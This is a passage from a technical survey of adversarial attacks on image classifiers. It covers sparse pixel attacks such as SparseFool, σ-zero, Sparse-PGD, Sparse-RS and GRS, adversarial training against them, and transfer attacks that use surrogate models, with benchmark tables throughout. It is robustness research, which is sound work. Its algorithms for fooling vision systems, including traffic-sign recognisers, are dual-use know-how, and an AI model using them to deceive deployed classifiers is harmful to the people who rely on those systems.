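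SparseFool keeps pixel values within their valid range as it searches. It first runs L2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, and computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there. It then changes the pixel value with the largest entry in w just enough to reach a flat approximation of the boundary. If the value hits black or white first, it stays there and the attack moves on to the next largest entry. Like DeepFool, the attack starts again from the new picture if the label hasn't changed. A setting λ makes it aim beyond the boundary, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

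This doesn't always give the fewest changes. For example, let w = (4, 3), let the picture be (0.9, 0.5), and suppose the score has to rise by 1.2. The first value can rise by only 0.1, which contributes 0.4, so the second has to rise by 0.267 to contribute the other 0.8. SparseFool therefore changes both values, with a total L1 change of 0.367. Raising only the second value, by 0.4, would also have worked, with a larger L1 change but a smaller L0 change.

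Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA and the one-pixel attack of 2017, which uses no gradients. The one-pixel attack runs an evolutionary search: it tries many candidate pixels and colours, and uses the best ones to generate new candidates. They started it with one pixel and allowed more until it succeeded. These are the median shares of changed pixels and the average times:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) |
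|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 1.27%, 0.69 s |
| JSMA | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 3.91%, 8.73 s |
| One-pixel attack | 9.43%, 310 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

The comparison is a little unfair to JSMA, which had to target a randomly chosen class even though any wrong label counted as success. The one-pixel attack ran on only 100 pictures, but it changed about two pixels per picture on CIFAR-10, which shows how far above the minimum SparseFool's pixel counts can be. SparseFool's main advantage was speed. On four ImageNet networks, it fooled the classifier on every picture, changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds.

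### σ-zero: making the count smooth

σ-zero replaces the count with a function that has a useful gradient:

L0(δ) ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, an unchanged value contributes 0 and a large change contributes almost 1. For δ = (0.9, 0.05, 0), the terms are 0.999, 0.714 and 0, so the sum is about 1.71, while the true count is 2. The function is about 3,000 times as steep at 0.05 as at 0.9. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost alone, as an L0 attack requires.

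The attack minimises the sum of a loss and this approximation, divided by the number of values d so that it stays between 0 and 1:

minimise max(m(x + δ), 0) + 1[f(x + δ) = y] + (1/d) Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here m is the margin, and the middle term is 1 while the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Once the label changes, the first two terms are zero and the attack only has to reduce the count. If the label changes back, the margin becomes positive and steers the search towards an error again. The attack therefore needs no constant like Carlini and Wagner's c. The middle term has no gradient, so it doesn't steer the search, but it ensures that a successful perturbation always scores better than a failed one.

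The attack starts with no perturbation, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3. It then repeats these steps, 1,000 times in the main experiments:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to δ.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Move δ against the gradient by η times this result, and clip the picture to the pixel range.
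4. Set every entry of δ smaller than τ in absolute value to zero.
5. Reduce η along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it approaches zero.
6. If the picture is now adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η to remove more changes. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.
7. If the picture is adversarial and has fewer changed values than the best one so far, save it.

In the example, step 4 sets the second entry to zero because 0.05 is below 0.3, leaving (0.9, 0, 0). The attack then checks whether the remaining change fools the network.

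The threshold also controls which values can enter the perturbation. In the first iteration, a value survives step 4 only if its derivative is at least 30% as large as the largest one. Once η falls below τ, an unchanged value can't enter, because a single step is too small to carry it over the threshold. Later iterations therefore mostly prune and adjust the set of values chosen earlier.

Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. On the most resistant CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 values out of 3,072. The median rose to 3,070 without the thresholding in step 4, and to 65 without the gradient scaling in step 2. They describe every component as essential, but using a fixed threshold left the median at 32 and lowered the share of pictures fooled with at most 50 changes only from 73.0% to 71.7%. They never removed the smooth count,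 which is the attack's central idea, so the test doesn't measure its contribution.

### How σ-zero compares with other attacks

The main experiments compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 networks: two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. The table gives the median number of changed values and the average time per picture for σ-zero and the two strongest competing minimum-norm attacks, the L0 version of fast minimum-norm (FMN) and Brendel–Bethge. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a picture the network already gets wrong and follows the class boundary towards the original.

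| Network | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 7 (0.6 s) | 7 (4.6 s) | 5 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 11 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 33 (1.1 s) | 17 (3.9 s) | 15 (1.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 32 (0.4 s) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) | 5 (1.2 s) |
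| ImageNet, trained against L∞ | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

All three attacks eventually fooled these networks on every picture, but they differed in how many values they changed and how long they took. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, σ-zero succeeded with at most 24 changed values on 76.5% of pictures, compared with 66.0% for Brendel–Bethge and 48.9% for FMN. σ-zero also had the smallest median number of changed values on 16 of the 18 networks. On the other two, the median was zero for every attack, because a picture the network already misclassifies counts as needing no change.

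That way of counting makes medians unreliable for comparing how robust networks are. σ-zero's median was 5 for the undefended ImageNet network and 3 for one trained against L∞ attacks. The trained network is less accurate on unaltered pictures, so more of its pictures counted as zero, which lowered its median. When σ-zero could change at most 24 values, it fooled the trained network less often, on 76.9% of pictures compared with 82.6% for the undefended one.

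With only 100 steps, σ-zero still found an adversarial example for every picture, while FMN's success rate on the network trained against L1 attacks fell to 43.9%. At that limit, Brendel–Bethge changed fewer values than σ-zero on several networks, including the L1-trained one (37 against 43), but took about ten times as long. σ-zero is clearly the best of these attacks when speed matters, though its lead in sparsity is fairly small on the most resistant networks. It also did best among the L0 attacks in AttackBench, on nine other networks, but several of the same researchers built both the attack and the benchmark.

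SparseFool did so badly in these tests that there seems to have been a problem with the code or the settings. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network it succeeded on 57% of pictures, usually by changing every value, although Modas and colleagues had reported 100% success on similar networks by changing about 1% of the pixels.

### Changing connected regions

L0 counts changes but ignores their size. Duhme and colleagues argue that tiny changes shouldn't count in full because nobody notices them, so they use measures such as Hoyer's, which is 0 when all changes are equal and 1 when only one value has changed. The perturbation (0.9, 0.05, 0) scores 0.93, close to a single change, while L0 counts it as two. In attacks limited by a p-norm, they found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations.

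A count also ignores where the changes lie, so L0 attacks often scatter them across the picture. Group-sparse attacks favour connected regions instead. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, present one called ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity). It slides a small window across the picture and, for every position, adds the penalty

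1 − exp(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the sum of the squared changes inside the window. When σ is small, the penalty is close to 1 if anything in the window has changed noticeably and 0 if nothing has. (This σ is a different setting from the one in σ-zero.)

The overlap between windows keeps the changes together. With windows of 4 by 4 pixels that move one pixel at a time, a changed pixel away from the edge lies in 16 windows. Changing its neighbour too affects only four more windows, compared with 16 for a distant pixel. ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty smooth and easy to minimise, and halves it in stages. It then rounds the pixel values to whole numbers, which removes the tiniest changes. If the network still gives the right label, ATOS starts again with more weight on the loss. With windows of a single colour value or a single pixel, the method becomes an ordinary sparse attack.

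The choice of window changes the result a good deal. These are the averages for untargeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet network, ResNet-152:

| What ATOS groups together | Changed pixels | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour values | 131 | 141 |
| Single pixels | 98 | 256 |
| Overlapping 16 × 16 windows | 666 | – |

An attack that minimises the number of changed colour values spreads them over more pixels than one that minimises the number of changed pixels, which usually changes several colour values in each. Requiring the changed pixels to form connected regions means that nearly seven times as many are needed. Limiting the size of each change has a similar effect. The single-pixel version needed 739 pixels when the largest change averaged 0.019, about five levels out of 255. A looser limit may add few pixels, though. On 100 ImageNet pictures, Modas and colleagues found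 that SparseFool needed hardly any more pixels with a limit of about 25 levels than with the full range.

Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS always succeeded and usually beat earlier group attacks. GSE, its strongest rival, used fewer pixels (558) in untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, but spread them more widely and failed on 1.6% of pictures. Heshmati and colleagues did not compare ATOS with σ-zero, so it's unclear which is better at ordinary sparse attacks.

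### What the changed pixels reveal

The locations of the pixels changed by a sparse perturbation may show what a network relies on. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues saw that SparseFool often changed pixels around animals' heads. When it made a network classify a bird as a plane, the changed pixels seemed to trace parts of a plane, such as wings or a tail, and when the new label was "deer", they resembled antlers. The researchers judged this by eye from selected pictures, and the pattern was less consistent on ImageNet.

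Part of the resemblance may come from attacks that change more pixels than they need to. When Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a black picture, people could recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack and none of the digits were recognisable, so the fewest pixels that make a network classify an image as a given digit need not look like that digit.

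The chosen pixels are also largely specific to one network. Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool's ImageNet examples fooled other networks 8% to 28% of the time, and took this as evidence of some shared information. But random changes to a similar number of values, each set to its minimum or maximum, fooled the networks 10% to 18% of the time. Examples made on two other networks fooled DenseNet-161 8.2% and 12.1% of the time, less often than random changes did (14.5%). The random changes did not exactly match SparseFool's in number or strength, but the comparison gives little evidence that its examples transfer to DenseNet-161.

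Adversarial training against L∞ attacks gives only modest protection against sparse ones. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of pixels that SparseFool changed from 1.27% to 2.44%. σ-zero changed a median of 11 values on a network trained this way, compared with 5 on an undefended one. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit different features of the picture. Training against L1 attacks, which also favour sparse changes, gave more protection against σ-zero, but the 32 values it changed are still only about 1% of those in a CIFAR-10 picture.

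Some patterns come from the network's design and have little to do with the object in the picture. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches before processing it, and Heshmati and colleagues show an example in which ATOS's changes follow those patches even when the attack doesn't group pixels. They also scored how much of a perturbation fell on pixels with high JSMA saliency, and ATOS scored higher than an earlier group attack. The score measures agreement with the network's gradients, so a high value doesn't mean a person would find the perturbation meaningful.

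On adversarially trained networks, ATOS's connected changes looked more like real parts of the target class. Heshmati and colleagues propose using them as counterfactual explanations, which are altered pictures that show what would have to change for the network to give another label. Their examples cover only two photographs and two networks. When the target was "snail", ATOS changed the same photograph differently for each network, so each explanation shows what makes one particular network label a picture "snail".

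## L0 attacks with a fixed number of pixels

Another kind of L0 attack can change up to a fixed number of pixels, k, to any colour. A pixel counts once, however many of its three colour values change. Fixing k lets researchers compare networks by their robust accuracy, and adversarial training also needs a fixed k. Most tests use k = 20 on CIFAR-10, about 2% of the pixels, and k = 50 on ImageNet, about 0.1% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 picture.

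### PGD₀: projecting onto k pixels

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to this budget. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on the whole picture and then finds the closest valid picture that differs from the original in at most k pixels. The set of allowed pictures is not convex, but this projection is still exact and easy to compute:

1. Clip every value to between 0 and 1.
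2. For each pixel, take the squared distance from its stepped value to its original value, and subtract the squared distance from its stepped value to its clipped value.
3. Keep the k pixels with the largest results at their clipped values, and return all the others to their original values.

Suppose a grey picture has three pixels, (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), a step takes them to (0.8, 1.3, 0.1), and the attack may change only k = 1 pixel. The second pixel moves furthest, but clipping reduces it from 1.3 to 1. The squared change minus the squared amount clipped is 0.09 for the first pixel, 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 for the second, and 0.01 for the third, so the attack keeps only the change to the first pixel.

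PGD₀ resets every pixel outside the chosen set to its original value after each step, so a new pixel can enter the set only if a single step changes it more than many steps have changed a pixel already there. Zhong and Liu (2024) report in *Sparse-PGD* that PGD₀ easily gets stuck at poor local maxima. Croce and Hein's other attack, CornerSearch, uses no gradients. It tries eight extreme colours at every pixel and then samples combinations of the most damaging changes. Croce and Hein tested both attacks with 100 pixels on Restricted ImageNet and found that CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of pictures and PGD₀ on 39.3%, though PGD₀ was much faster.

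### Sparse-PGD: separate searches for places and colours

Sparse-PGD splits the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p contains a colour change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 at the k pixels the attack changes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each pixel's colour change by its mask entry. Only the pixel range limits the colour changes, so the attack updates them with the sign steps of ordinary L∞ PGD.

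Small gradient steps can't update a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, uses the gradient to update the scores, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. Because picking the top k has no useful derivative, the attack leaves that operation out when it computes the gradient, much as BPDA does with a rounding step. A pixel's score rises if the colour change stored for it would raise the loss.

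The gradient for p can be projected or unprojected. The projected gradient includes the mask, so it updates the colours of only the k pixels now in use. The unprojected gradient leaves the mask out and updates the stored colours of all pixels, including those the mask might select later. The projected version refines the current set of pixels better and the unprojected one explores more, but neither is stronger on every network.

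Small changes in the scores often don't change which k pixels rank highest, so the search stalls. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the attack hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD resets all the scores to random values.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time in an attack on a network trained against L1 perturbations. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into p and m weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the redrawing lowered it to 18.1%.

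### Sparse-RS and the ensemble

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It starts with k random pixels and randomly sets each one's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1. At every step it restores some of the changed pixels, changes the same number of new ones, and runs the network once. It keeps the swap only if the loss moves closer to a misclassification. It swaps many pixels per step at first, and only one or two near the end.

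This simple search beat the white-box attacks available at the time. On two undefended ImageNet networks with k = 50, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% and 4.2%, compared with 13.0% and 18.8% for PGD₀. With k = 150, it fooled one of the networks on every picture the network had classified correctly, after a median of 25 tries.

Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Here it happened on undefended networks, so the problem probably lay with the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues blame the discrete structure of the allowed set, which doesn't suit continuous optimisation.

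Sparse-PGD closed much of the gap with Sparse-RS. In Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests at k = 20, it beat Sparse-RS on networks trained against L1 and L2 perturbations but lost to it on those trained against L∞ and L0. Zhong and Liu therefore combined the two in sparse-AutoAttack, which runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to get misclassified. The adaptive step size, momentum and DLR loss that make Auto-PGD strong under other norms did not help under L0.

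### Training against sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu also use a 20-step version of Sparse-PGD for adversarial training. They call the plain form sAT. A second form, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean picture if the attack changes the network's predictions. In both forms, the attack can change 120 pixels during training, to prepare the network for attacks that change 20. When sTRADES trained with only 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 34.0%, compared with about 62% for 120.

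Under sparse-AutoAttack with k = 20 pixels, the sAT network classified 36.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the sTRADES network 61.7%. Sparse-PGD alone left the sAT network at about 75% accuracy, while Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient, caused nearly all the errors. Training had therefore made the sAT network's gradients misleading to Sparse-PGD, the attack it was trained against.

Using twenty attack steps per weight update makes training slow, but one step is not enough. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that single-step training gives sAT a robust accuracy of 0.0% and sTRADES 31.0%. The one-step attack raised the accuracy of one of these sAT networks from 77.5% on clean pictures to 90.4% on altered ones.

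Under L∞ and L2, this kind of collapse usually comes from perturbations of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tried shrinking the one-step perturbations, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%, which suggests that the attack had chosen the wrong pixels. They also found that the training loss is rougher under L0 than under other norms, even when the attack can change only one pixel. A slight change in the weights can move the worst set of pixels to a different part of the picture, which makes the training gradient change abruptly.

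They smoothed the loss with soft labels and a mixture of clean and adversarial losses, and added random noise to the training pictures. One-step training then reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, while 20-step training took over five hours to reach 65.5%. Both networks were less accurate on clean pictures than the original sTRADES network, at about 82% compared with 89.8%.

### A proposal and an acceptance rule

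*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all these attacks as local searches over sets of k changed pixels and their colours. Each step proposes a new set, and an acceptance rule determines whether the search moves to it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose its proposals and accepts every one. Sparse-RS chooses its proposals without using the gradient and accepts only those that are improvements.

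Trusting the gradient is risky because a full pixel change is so large. Let v be the change to one pixel's colour values, g the margin's gradient with respect to those values, and Δm the true change in the margin. The first-order prediction of Δm is g·v, and its error has a limit:

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2 ≤ λC/2

C is the number of colour values per pixel, normally three, and λ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel changes. After a fraction t of the move, the gradient can differ from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖₂. Adding up the resulting errors over the whole move gives the first limit, and the second holds because each of the C colour values can change by at most 1.

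If λ = 0.2, the error can reach 0.3. Changing a pixel with a predicted gain of 0.5 is then sure to lower the margin, but changing one with a predicted gain of 0.1 may raise it. For a change of 8/255 per value, the prediction is about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the error limit is about 1,000 times smaller, which is why following the gradient works much better under L∞.

A worked example in the paper shows what the acceptance rule is worth when the gradient carries no information. Take a picture of 1,024 pixels with k = 20, and suppose that 50 of the pixels are helpful and the attack succeeds once it has 10 of them in its set. If the search accepts every proposal, each new set is no better than a blind guess, and its chance of success is at most

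C(20,10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

where C(20,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels from 20. That is about one success in 70 million steps.

Now suppose that the search swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. With j helpful pixels in place, a swap improves the set with probability

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find, the tenth takes about 45, and all ten together take about 300. The example assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, so the loss falls each time one is found. Real networks are less regular, although in the states the study measured, the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of its two halves.

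### What the gradient gets right

The bound needs λ, which nobody knows for a real network, and it assumes a smoothness that common networks have only in pieces. The study therefore measured the gradient's reliability directly. It stopped a search partway, made thousands of single-pixel changes, and compared their true effects with the predictions. These are the results shortly before step 1,000, with correlations in the first three rows:

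| Use of the gradient | Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 | Five ImageNet networks | sAT, sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a new pixel | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.21 to 0.04 | −0.29, −0.13 |
| Ranking pixels to add | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.17 to 0.12 | −0.24, −0.17 |
| Ranking pixels to drop | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.43 to 0.65 | −0.15, −0.14 |
| Picking the best of eight extreme colours (chance: 12.5%) | 26% to 36% | 15% to 23% | 13%, 11% |

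The predicted size of an effect is nearly useless in every case. Rankings of pixels to add are weak, and on ImageNet the top of the ranking can be the worst part. On two robust networks, adding the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted gains raised the margin on average instead of lowering it. Rankings of pixels to drop are much better on ImageNet.

According to the paper, the most reliable way to use the gradient at a single pixel is to choose the colour from its sign. This matches the results on CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, but on ImageNet the sign does only slightly better than chance. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, the gradient is useless for choosing colours and points the wrong way in its other uses.

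### One step of GRS

The attack built on these measurements is called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It already has the margin and gradient at its current picture, and one step goes as follows:

1. Decide how many pixels to swap. The number starts at 80% of k, or 16 pixels for k = 20, and halves at fixed points in the run.
2. For every unchanged pixel, compute the predicted fall in the margin if each of its colour values goes to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
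3. For every changed pixel, compute how much its present change contributes to lowering the margin, again from the gradient.
4. Draw the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high predicted gains. Draw the pixels to drop with a stronger preference for low contributions. Skip any pixel that the search has proposed since it last accepted a move.
5. Restore the dropped pixels and give the new ones the colours from step 2.
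6. Run the network forwards and backwards on the result. If the margin is lower, keep the new picture and its gradient and clear the list of skipped pixels. Otherwise go back to the old picture.

The attack stops when the margin becomes negative. As an example of step 2, a pixel has colour values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the margin's derivatives with respect to them are (−1, 2, 0.4). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by 1.8 and 0.2. The pixel's predicted gain is the sum of these, 2.8.

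In step 4, a temperature T controls how strongly the draw is biased towards high-scoring pixels. The attack standardises the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its standardised score. For adding, it uses T = 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For dropping, it uses T = 1 because that ranking is often more reliable, and the same pixel would be 7.4 times as likely. If the gradient is misleading, a mild bias wastes some proposals, but the acceptance rule still prevents the search from moving to a worse picture.

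### How GRS compares

The tests gave every attack 10,000 iterations. The table shows robust accuracy, with the better of the two Sparse-PGD versions for each network:

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ (five networks) | 20 | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
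| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 (four networks) | 20 | 5.8–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained ResNets (three networks) | 50 | 5.3–10.6% | 6.5–9.5% | 4.2–7.6% | 4.0–7.7% |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained vision transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

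These rows and the undefended CIFAR-10 network at k = 10 make up the 18 main settings. GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it on 17 of them, and its lead was statistically significant on eight. PGD₀ and the minimum-norm attack σ-zero did much worse on the CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ or L2 attacks, leaving accuracy at 15–30% and 19–37% respectively. The comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage because it minimises the number of changed colour values rather than changed pixels.

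The exception was a ResNet-18 trained against L2 perturbations, whose accuracy fell to 6.4% under GRS and 4.7% under sparse-AutoAttack. An earlier version of GRS still did worse than sparse-AutoAttack on this network with more than twice as many steps, so a longer search may not be enough. GRS also did worse on the undefended ImageNet network at k = 100, where it left accuracy at 0.9% and sparse-AutoAttack left it at 0.3%, and in one of three runs at k = 50. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled the network on 455 pictures that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack on 263 that GRS missed, so it is worth running both when there is enough compute.

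GRS takes less computation than the full ensemble. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 10,000 iterations of GRS take 30,000 passes per picture, and the full ensemble takes up to 70,000. On one graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while the ensemble's three attacks took 527 to 699 seconds. This 3.7 to 5.0 times difference overstates GRS's advantage, because all three attacks were timed on every picture, while the real ensemble skips pictures that an earlier attack has already solved. The official code for Sparse-RS is also slow.

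Removing the acceptance rule weakened GRS far more than any other change. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 networks tested and by 9.1 to 24.0 on ImageNet. On one L∞-trained network, it rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. Removing the gradient from an earlier version of GRS, but keeping the rule, raised robust accuracy on that network only from 4.3% to 7.5%.

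Other attacks may depend less on the acceptance rule. Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, yet it left the same network at 9.4%, probably because its scores carry information from one step to the next. GRS proposes changes at random, and only the acceptance rule preserves its progress.

There is no explanation yet for why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, where the measurements give no reason to use the gradient.

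### From one norm to another

Robustness under one norm is weak evidence of robustness under another. Zhong and Liu measured robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of training:

| Training | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against L2 | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against L1 | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
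| Against L0, with PGD₀ | 13.9–15.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against L0, sAT | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| Against L0, sTRADES | 71.6% | 61.7% |

The L0 rows use separate networks for the two budgets. Training against L∞ or L2 raises the number of pixels that an attacker needs, but changing 20 pixels is enough to defeat most of the protection. This is unsurprising because turning 20 black pixels white gives a perturbation of size 1 in L∞, 7.7 in L2 and 60 in L1, while these networks were trained with budgets of 0.031, 0.5 and 12. Only the L1 budget has room for one such pixel. Training with PGD₀, a weak L0 attack, gave less protection than training against L∞, so choosing the right norm isn't enough.

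The weakness extends to traffic signs. Zhong and Liu trained an ordinary network on photographs of German signs, and it classified 99.9% of clean pictures correctly. When sparse-AutoAttack could change 600 pixels, about 1.2% of each enlarged picture, accuracy fell to 0.3%. A network trained with sAT kept 85.4% accuracy under the same attack.

Croce and Hein found a more extreme case in 2019. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ attacks seemed to keep 60.0% accuracy when PGD₀ could change 15 pixels, but CornerSearch reduced its accuracy to zero. An undefended network kept 9.2% under CornerSearch. Croce and Hein also tried an attack that could make only slight changes to the brightness of 100 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. Against the gradient version of that attack, L∞ training gave 50.4% robust accuracy and L0 training gave 34.6%, so limiting the size of each change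 reversed the ranking of the two training methods.

Even the L0 figures for sAT and sTRADES may be far too high. Zhong and Liu also ran a version of sparse-AutoAttack that changes square patches of pixels. With two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it cut the sTRADES network's robust accuracy to 46.7%. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker free to change any 20 pixels could make the same changes. The network's true robust accuracy at k = 20 therefore can't be above 46.7%, so the ensemble's 61.7% was an overestimate, and GRS's 58.0% almost certainly was too. Zhong and Liu instead treat the result as a failure to generalise to a new kind of perturbation.

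The likely reason is that patches leave far fewer placements to search. There are about 400,000 ways to place two 3 by 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 picture, and about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu also used smaller steps for patches. The gap is wider on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where an sAT network kept 61.2% when any 200 pixels could be changed, but only 10.0% when those pixels had to form two 10 by 10 patches.

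## From known weights and pixel files to unknown models and printed objects

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's weights and change pixel values directly in the image file. Someone who wants to fool a passing car or a shop's camera usually has access to neither the weights nor the file. They have to guess what the model is like, and they can only change the scene in front of the lens.

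### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to fragile patterns that different networks share. But a perturbation also exploits quirks specific to the surrogate, and a longer search finds more of these quirks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared dozens of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the limit at which most people noticed the changes in the bird survey. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture. One fast gradient sign step fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 54.6% of pictures. Ten smaller steps raised success on ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to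 99.6%, but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%.

Momentum reduces this overfitting by keeping a running total of past gradients:

g_{t+1} = μg_t + ∇ₓL(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α sign(g_{t+1}))

The constant μ sets how much of the old total carries over. If μ = 1 and the rescaled derivative for one pixel value is 0.004 at the first step and −0.001 at the second, the total is 0.003, so the value keeps rising. A brief change in the derivative's sign, which may come from a quirk of the surrogate, no longer reverses the direction of the search.

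Input variation works on the picture instead. Before computing each gradient, the attacker resizes the picture at random and pads it back to its original size, so the perturbation can't depend on exactly where each pixel falls. Other attacks look for a flat region, where the loss stays high if the picture changes slightly, because a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss may not exist in the target's. MEF does this. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, randomly varies both the picture and the surrogate. These are the shares of pictures misclassified, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, in the last columns:

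| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

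An unfamiliar architecture therefore no longer gives an undefended network much protection against untargeted attacks, at least at this large budget. Many of the newer attacks use more computation because they compute gradients on many altered copies of the picture at every step. Transfer also depends on direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that examples made on Inception-v3 fool a vision transformer much less often than examples made on the transformer fool Inception-v3.

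An adversarially trained network was harder to fool. OPS reached 60.9% on it and iterative gradient sign 39.7%. Those rates include any pictures the network would have mislabeled without an attack. Most of the weaker attacks scored close to 40%, so such errors probably account for much of that figure.

### Several surrogates at once

A perturbation that has to fool several networks can't depend as much on the quirks of one. The simplest ensemble attack raises a weighted sum of their losses:

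maximise Σ wₘLₘ(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here Lₘ is the loss of surrogate m and wₘ is its weight. An attacker can also average the logits or the probabilities. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together and fooled ViT on 32.2% of pictures and Swin on 65.3%. The momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone had fooled ViT on 14.5% and Swin on 28.1%.

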